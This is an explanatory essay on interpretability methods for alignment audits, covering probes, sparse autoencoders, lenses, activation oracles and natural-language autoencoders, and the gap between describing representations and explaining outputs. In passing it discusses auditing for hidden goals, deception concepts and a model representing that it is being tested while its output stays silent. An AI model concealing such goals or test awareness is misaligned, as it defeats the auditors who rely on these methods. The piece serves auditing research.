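# Describing a model's representations versus explaining its outputs: what alignment auditing requires

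## What is the difference between describing a model's representations and explaining its outputs?

Interpretability is the study of the inner workings of trained AI models. It exists because nobody writes the program that a language model runs. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights. The resulting network can translate, write code or refuse a request by methods that its makers never specified. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this makes the field strange, because researchers can read every number in a network, repeat any experiment exactly and change any part, yet they still do not understand how the network as a whole works.

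Describing a model's representations means establishing what information its internal states carry, while explaining its outputs means establishing what causes it to produce one output rather than another. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The cause may be an underlying concept of toxicity or a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A researcher could well find traces of both inside the model and still not know which one led to the refusal. The difference matters because a model that relies on the concept of toxicity is much more likely to behave safely on new requests.

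An alignment audit is a systematic investigation into whether a model has undesired goals or behaviours. An auditor who confuses describing a model's representations with explaining its outputs may blame the wrong part of the model, or clear one that deserved a closer look.

### From text to activations to output

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and adds information about the token's position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the rest of the processing as parallel streams, one for each token, that flow through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another, and a small feed-forward network transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to the stream, so the next layer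 works on a revised version. After the last layer, the model turns the final list of numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something, such as the topic of a text or the age of a user. A feature is a single direction or unit in the activations that researchers treat as standing for one concept. Individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts because, as Millière and Buckner explain, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap, which causes some interference between them. Researchers therefore look for directions that span many units,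 and they have to show in each case that the direction represents the concept they label it with.

An intervention is a change to an input or an activation, made to see how it affects the output. A researcher can change the input by, for example, deleting a sentence from the prompt. Inside the model, they can remove a component's contribution (ablation), copy an activation from one run into another (activation patching), or add a chosen direction to the activations (steering).

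### A catalogue and a causal account

A descriptive catalogue lists which representations a model has and when they are active, but not what they cause. Researchers compile one with tools such as probes (small classifiers that read a chosen property from the activations) and sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary). A causal account identifies the factors, inside the model or in its input, that produce an output, so that changing them changes the output in a predicted way. It may involve a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is thought to carry out a particular task. It can also be based only on inputs and outputs. For example, if removing one sentence from a prompt reliably turns a refusal into compliance, that is causal evidence.

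Millière and Buckner use an analogy to illustrate what a catalogue of a model's representations leaves open. If someone threw block letters spelling a word into a pond, an observer with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples. Yet nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word, let alone understands it, because nothing in the pond depends on what the word was.

Philosophers often use "representation" to mean more than information that can be recovered from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner, as well as Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Successful probing is evidence for only the first condition. That is enough to catalogue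 what information the activations carry, but a reader who sees "the model represents deception" may assume, without evidence, that the other two conditions also hold.

For the causal account there is a simple measure. Mueller and colleagues treat a network as a graph in which inputs cause intermediate states and intermediate states cause outputs. They call an intermediate state a mediator, and they measure its influence by its indirect effect:

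IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the mediator, and m is the quantity the researcher wants to track, such as the probability of a refusal. The first term is the value of m when the mediator takes its natural value z₁. The second is the value of m when the researcher forces the mediator to z₂, which might be taken from a different prompt, averaged over many prompts, or set to zero. If the probability of refusal is 0.9 in the ordinary run and 0.2 in the altered one, the indirect effect is 0.7. The "do" means that the researcher sets the mediator's value instead of waiting for it to occur, as one would for a catalogue entry.

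Describing a model's representations can still be the first step toward a causal explanation of its outputs. Millière and Buckner describe a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to find the activations that tracked whether a subject was singular or plural. When they modified those activations, the model got better at making its verbs agree, which showed that the activations affected its output.

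### What philosophers of science ask of an explanation

The distinction is older than neural networks. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) concluded that biologists usually explain things by describing a mechanism. They define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their example is the way one nerve cell signals to another. The first cell releases molecules, which drift across a gap and bind to receptors, and the binding changes the electrical state of the second cell. If a mechanism runs from A to B to C, a complete description must include the activities that lead from A to B and from B to C. A biologist who cannot say what one of those activities is has not explained that step.

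Machamer and colleagues consider it artificial to describe a mechanism only by its parts, their properties and the relation of inputs to outputs, because such a description leaves out what the parts do. For example, pneumonia disappears because of something penicillin does, which naming the drug does not describe. The same reasoning applies to interpretability, where a feature labelled "harmful request" does not explain a refusal until somebody shows what later layers do with it.

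Later philosophers loosened the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal version that many now accept, in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for a phenomenon. This version drops the requirement of regularity so that it can include mechanisms that work only once, which is useful to an auditor who has a single alarming transcript to explain.

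All of these definitions depend on the idea of a cause, and philosophers disagree about what a cause is. Interpretability researchers mostly borrow James Woodward's account, in which one thing causes another, roughly, if someone could change the second by intervening on the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001) describes causes, in theories of this kind, as "handles or devices for manipulating effects". Millière and Buckner add that the intervention must change the effect while everything else stays fixed, and that the relation runs one way, so altering the effect does not alter the cause.

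This differs from what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a statistically relevant explanation, where X explains Y whenever knowing X changes the probability of Y. By that definition, ice cream sales would help explain shark attacks because both rise in hot weather, even though banning ice cream would not prevent any attacks.

An explanation can meet Woodward's test by identifying what an investigator could change to alter a behaviour, even if the steps between the change and the behaviour are unknown. The definition from Machamer and colleagues requires those steps as well. A good deal of later disagreement about audits comes from treating these two standards as the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the manipulation view also object that it concerns what would happen under possible changes, when an explanation should address what actually happened.

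Models that only redescribe a phenomenon are at the opposite end from both. A language model does predict the next token and multiply matrices, but Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to think that such facts settle what the model can or cannot do. Even writing out the entire network as one exact mathematical function would bring us no closer to explaining why it refused a particular request. A catalogue of features is much more informative, since it translates the numbers into terms a person can read, but it is still only a redescription unless someone adds the causal links.

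### Three levels of evidence, with refusal as the example

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into a hierarchy of three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this hierarchy to interpretability, using the refusal of harmful requests as their running example. They hold that evidence from one level does not support a claim at the next level up.

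To test for association, a researcher gathers prompts, observes whether the model refuses each one, and checks whether a layer's representation h predicts the refusal y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This evidence does not show that the layer computes refusal, or that the model represents refusal there in the demanding sense. An earlier layer might encode another concept that influences both the activations and the refusal, which would produce the same statistics.

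To reach the level of intervention, the researcher overwrites the representation with a chosen value h̃, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. A difference supports the claim that intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, because other pathways in the model may also be able to produce refusals. It also does not show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. With steering, the added direction may also mix several concepts, or may affect the output through a pathway the model never uses on its own.

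Counterfactual questions concern one particular event. For example, if a model complied with a jailbreak prompt, what change to its activations would have made it refuse? A sound answer supports a claim about that run but does not by itself support claims about other prompts. Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the background factors from what happened, change the variable of interest, and compute the result with those background factors held constant. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching carries out only the second step, and that most counterfactual claims in the field are interventional results described in counterfactual language.

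That verdict seems too strict for the simplest cases. The prompt and the weights determine every activation, so in a single pass through the network there are no hidden background factors to infer. A researcher can overwrite an activation, run the same prompt again and see what the model outputs. Interpreting the edit is harder. To get from "had these numbers been different" to "had the model recognised the request as harmful", a researcher needs a hypothesis about what the numbers represent and what else should have stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open research question when patching and true counterfactual reasoning coincide.

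Their practical proposal does not depend on the answer to that question. They hold that anyone who makes a claim about a model's internals should name the exact quantity the claim is about, which statisticians call the estimand, and the class of interventions that would test it. A probe's estimand is how well a concept can be decoded. How much the output shifts when someone perturbs that concept is a different estimand, and a high probe score does not measure it. So "we found the honesty feature" would become something like "adding this direction at this layer, at this strength, raises the rate of honest answers by this much on these prompts", which other people can check.

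They also ask researchers to state which rival explanations their experiments cannot tell apart. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and each produced a seemingly valid explanation of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent with each other.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of each claim's method with the level its wording suggested. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language that allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. In a typical case, the evidence came from activation patching, but the paper said that a component "encodes" something or that "the circuit" had been found. In about 12% of claims, the wording was two levels above the method.

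These figures deserve some caution. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the primary annotation, and when seven models repeated the sorting, they agreed only moderately on how strong the claims were. Explicit hedges did not lower a claim's score, and a more lenient reading of phrases like "the circuit" reduces the share to 47%. The classification of methods is also inconsistent. The annotation guide places causal scrubbing, which tests a proposed mechanism by replacing activations on a large scale, at the counterfactual level, while another appendix cites it as a source of interventional evidence. Joshi and colleagues say that nobody should read the result, which is about wording, as proof that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. The wording still matters because people who commission audits will often read it and not the methods section.

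Some researchers doubt that keeping track of these distinctions is necessary. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach in which researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal and judge a method by whether it succeeds at them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations of the model's internals that would succeed on that task but fail on the real one. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders, which fail when the data shift away from the training distribution. Their objection is strong whenever the real task differs from the test, as it nearly always does for an auditor.

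### The dispute over the word "mechanistic"

Much of this research is called "mechanistic interpretability", but research with that label does not always give a causal account. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found the label used for research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network, for any research that inspects a model's internals, for the work of one particular community of researchers, and for the whole field of interpretability. The term's meaning broadened after Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined it around 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier.

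A descriptive catalogue is not mechanistic under the narrow technical definition, because it only correlates activations with inputs and outputs. Mueller and colleagues favour a causal definition of this sort, so they class sparse autoencoders as correlational and circuit discovery as causal. Some researchers require more, namely a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate how much this excludes with induction heads, one of the best-known findings in the field. Given the sequence ABABA, these attention heads attend to the token that followed an earlier A, which helps the model predict B. A full explanation under the stricter definition would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern and how attention to an earlier B leads to a prediction of B. Most early work in the field would not meet this definition, and few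 researchers have adopted it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to the strict view. For them, a valid mechanistic explanation concerns the network itself rather than the software around it, refers to things that really exist in the model, makes predictions that could turn out false, and traces a continuous causal chain, much as Machamer and colleagues required of biologists. It must match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Yet their list of mechanistic methods in *Evaluating Explanations* includes sparse autoencoders and plain clustering, neither of which traces a causal chain by itself. They also accept that the right level of precision depends on what a person wants to do. A rough explanation is enough for steering a model crudely, but not for guarantees about a critical system.

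A paper or tool described as "mechanistic" may offer a catalogue of a model's representations, a causal account of its outputs, or some of each. An auditor can only tell which by looking at what the researchers changed and what they measured.

### Four questions an auditor may ask

An auditor may be asking any of four questions about a model, and they don't all share the same standard of success.

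Sometimes an auditor has no incident to explain and wants to know whether the model contains anything suspicious enough to examine further, such as information about being tested or a concept of deceiving the user that becomes active during ordinary work.

Explaining an output means finding what caused a particular behaviour. If a model complied with a dangerous request or lied about what it had done, the auditor looks for the factor in the prompt or the activations that, if changed, would have led to a different result.

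An auditor wants to know what the model would do in conditions the audit did not test. Users will bring prompts outside the audit's limited set, and the model might then drop a behaviour it showed in the test or show a new one. The conditions also include the surrounding software. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that people interact with whole systems, in which a model may have tools, special prompts or other models to work with, and that an explanation of the network alone may not apply to the system.

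Ruling out a danger requires showing that it is absent for every input in some range, including inputs nobody tried. An auditor who searches for a hidden goal and finds none may still not know whether the model lacks the goal or the search was too weak to find it.

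## How do researchers catalogue what a model represents?

An auditor with no incident to explain starts by finding out what the model's activations contain. The methods differ mostly in where the concepts come from. A researcher using a probe chooses one concept in advance and looks for it. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of candidate features, which someone must then interpret. Several newer tools describe activations in words, which makes them easy to use, but users can easily trust these descriptions too much.

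### Atlases of image models

The first large catalogues described image classifiers. The basic technique researchers used was feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels until the picture strongly activates a chosen neuron. If the result is full of fur and pointed ears, the neuron probably responds to something like cats.

In 2019 Shan Carter, Chris Olah and colleagues extended this to whole layers with the Activation Atlas. They ran a million photographs through a classifier called InceptionV1, kept one activation from each, and used an algorithm to arrange the activations on a flat map with similar ones close together. Then they divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each square and generated a picture for each average. Readers judged the atlas without a numerical score, by eye and by whether they could draw testable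 predictions from it. For example, the map showed noodles among the activations that favoured the label "wok", and pasting noodles onto a photograph of a frying pan could change its label to "wok".

Text has no pixels to adjust smoothly, so researchers who study language models mostly use other methods.

### Linear probes

A probe needs examples with known answers. To find out whether activations carry the age of the user, a researcher collects conversations with younger and older users, records the activation h at a chosen layer for each one, and fits a linear classifier:

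p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here y = 1 might mean that the user is over 40. The weights w form a list as long as h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a toy activation h = (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to fit the known answers and leaves the language model itself unchanged. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines a probe as "a freshly fitted linear decoder", so the classifier is something the researcher adds and not part of the model.

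A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property from a model's activations. It gives the auditor a probability for each token or conversation. Researchers score it on held-out examples, usually by accuracy. They keep it linear because a more powerful classifier might itself compute the property from other information in the activations. Probes take little compute to run, but each one finds only the property it was trained to detect, and it is hard to collect labelled examples of the states auditors care about most, such as an intention to deceive.

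### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that copying would be trivial without some restriction on the code, the intermediate representation from which the network reconstructs the input. Traditional autoencoders make the code smaller than the input, which forces the network to find a concise description. A sparse autoencoder can have a code much larger than the input, but training penalises it for using many of the code's units at once. This suits language models if only a few of their many overlapping features are active at any moment.

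The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(W h + c)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be switched off completely. W, c and b are learned numbers, and each d is a learned direction with a fixed length of 1. Together the directions make up the dictionary. Training minimises

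‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, h = (2.0, 1.9, 2.3), and b is zero. The dictionary contains a direction (1, 0, 0), labelled "French text" by researchers, and a direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), labelled "cooking". The encoder gives French text a strength of 2, cooking a strength of 3 and everything else zero. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 1.8, 2.4). The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With λ = 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and the total loss is 1.52. A third feature with direction (0, 0.71, −0.71) and a strength of about 0.14 could remove the remaining error, but it would increase the penalty by 0.042 while reducing the squared error by only 0.02. Training therefore favours leaving it off,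 and the catalogue entry for this activation is "French text, cooking".

A real dictionary may have millions of directions. The auditor sees which are active on each token and how strongly. Researchers score the autoencoder by how closely it reconstructs activations, how few features it needs, and how much worse the language model predicts text when they replace h with ĥ. None of these scores measures whether a person can understand the features. Šekrst and Geld emphasise that an unreadable dictionary would earn the same training score as a readable one. Many directions do correspond to recognisable concepts, but someone has to check each one separately.

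### Labels and how to test them

To label a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. OpenAI researchers automated this in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, and others soon applied it to sparse autoencoders. The OpenAI researchers scored each label by having a second model use only the label to predict how active the feature would be on each token of a new text. The score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations.

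This tests whether a label predicts when a feature fires. But a label can pass by naming something that merely accompanies the real trigger. If most harmful requests in a set of texts mention weapons, the labels "harmful request" and "weapons" would score about equally well, and researchers would need different texts to tell them apart. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI team acknowledged this weakness.

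More recent tests are harder to pass. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, though, so a description that was much too broad would often pass. Their simulation test is more informative. They removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then substituted the activity predicted from its description. When the neuron was strongly active, this recovered 73% of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

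A label based on the inputs that activate a feature can also miss how the feature affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings: text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the Gospel writer John. The neuron's existing automated description, based on when it activates, did not mention John.

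### Lenses

*The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as something that turns activations into output a person can more or less read, usually a ranking of tokens. The simplest is the logit lens. A language model multiplies the activation from its last layer by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This works reasonably well near the end of the network, but further back it often produces nonsense, because earlier layers may encode the same concept along different directions.

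Anthropic researchers introduced a correction in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens starts by asking what would happen to the final layer if someone nudged an activation slightly. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the answer for one prompt. The researchers average it over many positions t in a text, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand prompts:

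J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The function norm rescales the numbers as the model does before its last step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The tuned lens, an older alternative, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final predictions. The Anthropic team found that the tuned lens tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

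The auditor sees a ranked list of words for every layer and position. In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" was the top word across a range of layers. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Without the instruction, the relevant concept almost never appeared. Experiments like these also serve as quality tests, because the researchers know which concept should appear.

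The standard lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. The part of an activation that it can express as a short list of words never accounted for more than 10% of the variation. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept. In one of the paper's examples, the model continued a story set in the past and chose suitable words, so it must have had some information about the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked directly when the events took place.

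Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to the averaging, which weights every position equally even though some contribute very erratic derivatives. Their version groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

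The Jacobian lens falls between a catalogue and a causal account, because it is built from causal effects averaged over a thousand prompts. It lists the words that an activation would tend to make the model produce across many contexts, which may differ from what the activation did in the conversation under investigation. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, similarly distinguishes the space of words that the lens picks out from the model's actual "cognitive space", which the lens can at best approximate.

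### Activation oracles

A list of words may be hard to interpret, and an auditor often has a specific question. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, demonstrated one on a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which it had to lead the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle named both the goal of the game and the secret word.

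Researchers need questions with known answers both to train an activation oracle and to measure its accuracy. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training recipe combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task in which the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after the activations it receives. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more varied data kept improving the results, even on tasks quite unlike those in training.

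However, an oracle's correct answer can be misleading. An activation carries much information about the surrounding text, so the oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this text inversion and counts it among the main reasons oracles are hard to evaluate. An oracle could correctly say that a user is angry by inferring it from the reconstructed text, even if the model under study never represented anger.

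The wording of the question is another source of error. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles with a deliberately simple recipe and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up answer about memorable brand names. A question indicates what kind of answer is wanted, so an oracle can produce a plausible one whether or not the activation supports it.

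### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026 as a way to get descriptions without asking a question. An NLA describes an activation in English instead of using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, receives the activation where a word would normally enter the network and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's earlier layers, then estimates the original activation from the text alone.

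If z is the text and AR(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which it produces several descriptions of the same activation and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

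An NLA with 30% of the error of that crude guess has an FVE of 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, let alone true. In some early training runs, the text drifted into garbled strings while the FVE went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser to imitate Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised it for straying too far from that style. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

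The descriptions could still be false. A library's shelf mark identifies exactly one book but gives a reader almost no information about its contents. Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows that an NLA's text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. There is evidence that a text can do the first without doing the second well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

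False statements can help with reconstruction. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA's description named a royal chronicle that the text did not mention, but the false claim still pointed the reconstructor towards Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, deleting true ones harmed reconstruction most on average, followed by false claims related to the topic and then irrelevant ones. Reconstruction improved during training, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Claims were more often right when they described general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The team therefore reads NLA output for themes and checks important findings with other methods.

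More training does not reliably improve the descriptions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them throughout training. Every score rose over the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions got worse at revealing which mathematical technique the model had used and in which period a book was written, even though reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that training replaced details of little use to the reconstructor with more useful ones.

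They also tried rewarding truth directly. For the last 50 rounds, a judge model rewarded claims that the source text confirmed and penalised claims that it contradicted. This made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, whereas using the same reward throughout training had made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. But the judge can only check claims about the text, and an auditor is more interested in claims such as "the model suspects a test", which can't be checked against any passage.

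The descriptions still contain real information. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age group, a writer's native language and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the original text. The activations evidently contained information that was missing from the model's answers. Auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 had already used NLAs to look for cases where the model represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it.

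### Are neurons or learned dictionaries the better units?

To catalogue what a model represents, researchers have to decide what counts as an entry. Neurons would be the obvious choice, since they are already part of the model. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's feed-forward networks, and it adds its own fixed vector to the stream of activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. Researchers moved away from neurons largely because so many respond to unrelated concepts, such as one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that features overlap because the network has too many of them. If this is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before reading them, and they use sparse autoencoders to do so. Early results seemed to support this explanation. In a 2023 study of a small language model,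 the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. By the most generous measure OpenAI used that year, its automated labels explained only about 1.7% of neurons.

Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread the evidence. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes many messy neurons in the old image model to flaws in its architecture. After later improvements to the design, with size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

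Cammarata thinks much of what looks like a jumble of responses comes from a neuron gradually coming to respond to things related to what it first detected. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think they were unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends a lot on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single function.

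Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what a neuron's output adds to the model's computation. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a reader can still follow how the model recalls it.

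This is weaker than the claim that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions and still satisfy the weaker claim. A neuron's catalogue entry can also depend on whether the auditor wants to know what activates it or what it does. The "John" neuron's triggers, a hacking tool and a Gospel, have little in common, but its output is the same word each time.

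Another argument for dictionaries was that they describe each activation with few features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be just as sparse. Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of one model they studied, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, which is too many for anyone to read, even if each entry is clear.

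Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream that carries information between layers, where it is needed more, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, neurons could be readable even though the activations that probes, lenses and NLAs work on are tangled.

Neurons now look much easier to interpret than researchers once thought. For an auditor, they have the advantage of being actual parts of the model, whereas a dictionary of learned features is an approximation that could miss something important. Dictionaries can still be useful, since a concept spread over many neurons may be easier to find as one learned feature. Shone and Dunlap's second part uses neurons for safety tasks, including the search for hidden behaviours.

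### What a perfect catalogue would leave out

Even if the dispute were settled and every entry in the catalogue were correct, an auditor who saw "dangerous chemical", "fiction" and "student" all active on a refused prompt would still not know which of them contributed to the refusal.

Calculating from a model's weights how strongly each feature feeds into the next can give misleading results, even with a perfect set of features, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. All the features write to and read from the same stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are features, so their connections overlap. Two features that are never active together can therefore appear to have a strong connection that plays no part in what the model does. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens.

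The catalogued features may also affect the output in combination. One model might refuse whenever "dangerous chemical" is active, and another only when "dangerous chemical" is active and "fiction" is weak. Given a request with no story, both would refuse and have the same catalogue entries. To tell them apart, the auditor has to add a story, or strengthen the "fiction" feature directly, and see which model still refuses.

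## Does finding information inside a model show that the model uses it?

No, a successful probe shows only that a property can be read from a model's activations. The model may not use that property, and this can happen even in a network with only two hidden units.

### A network with an unused unit

Suppose a network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Unit A copies x₁, unit B copies x₂, and the output y copies unit B:

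A = x₁

B = x₂

y = B

A probe trained on the hidden units to predict x₁ will be right every time, because unit A holds exactly that value. But changing unit A never changes the output, so its indirect effect is zero on every input. A description of the network's representations should therefore include x₁, but an explanation of its output should not.

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ agree on 95% of inputs. Unit A then matches the output 95% of the time, although it contributes nothing to it. Unit B matches every time, but a researcher who samples 20 inputs has a 36% chance of finding none where x₁ and x₂ disagree. In that case, observing the units on those inputs can't distinguish them. Flipping each unit once would show which one affects the output.

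In an audit, x₁ might be "the request mentions a weapon", x₂ "the request is harmful", and y a refusal. An auditor who found unit A could use it to predict refusals well, but would have the wrong explanation for them.

### The classic studies of probing

Early doubts about probes were about the probe itself. By 2019 researchers could read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, with about 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether the activations really encoded parts of speech or the probe had simply learned to assign them. To find out, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept that tag fixed wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The tags meant nothing, so a probe could succeed at this control task only by recognising words and memorising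 their tags. They defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the random tags, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have memorised most of its answers. The choice of measure also changed which ELMo layer looked better, since the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy but the second gave higher selectivity.

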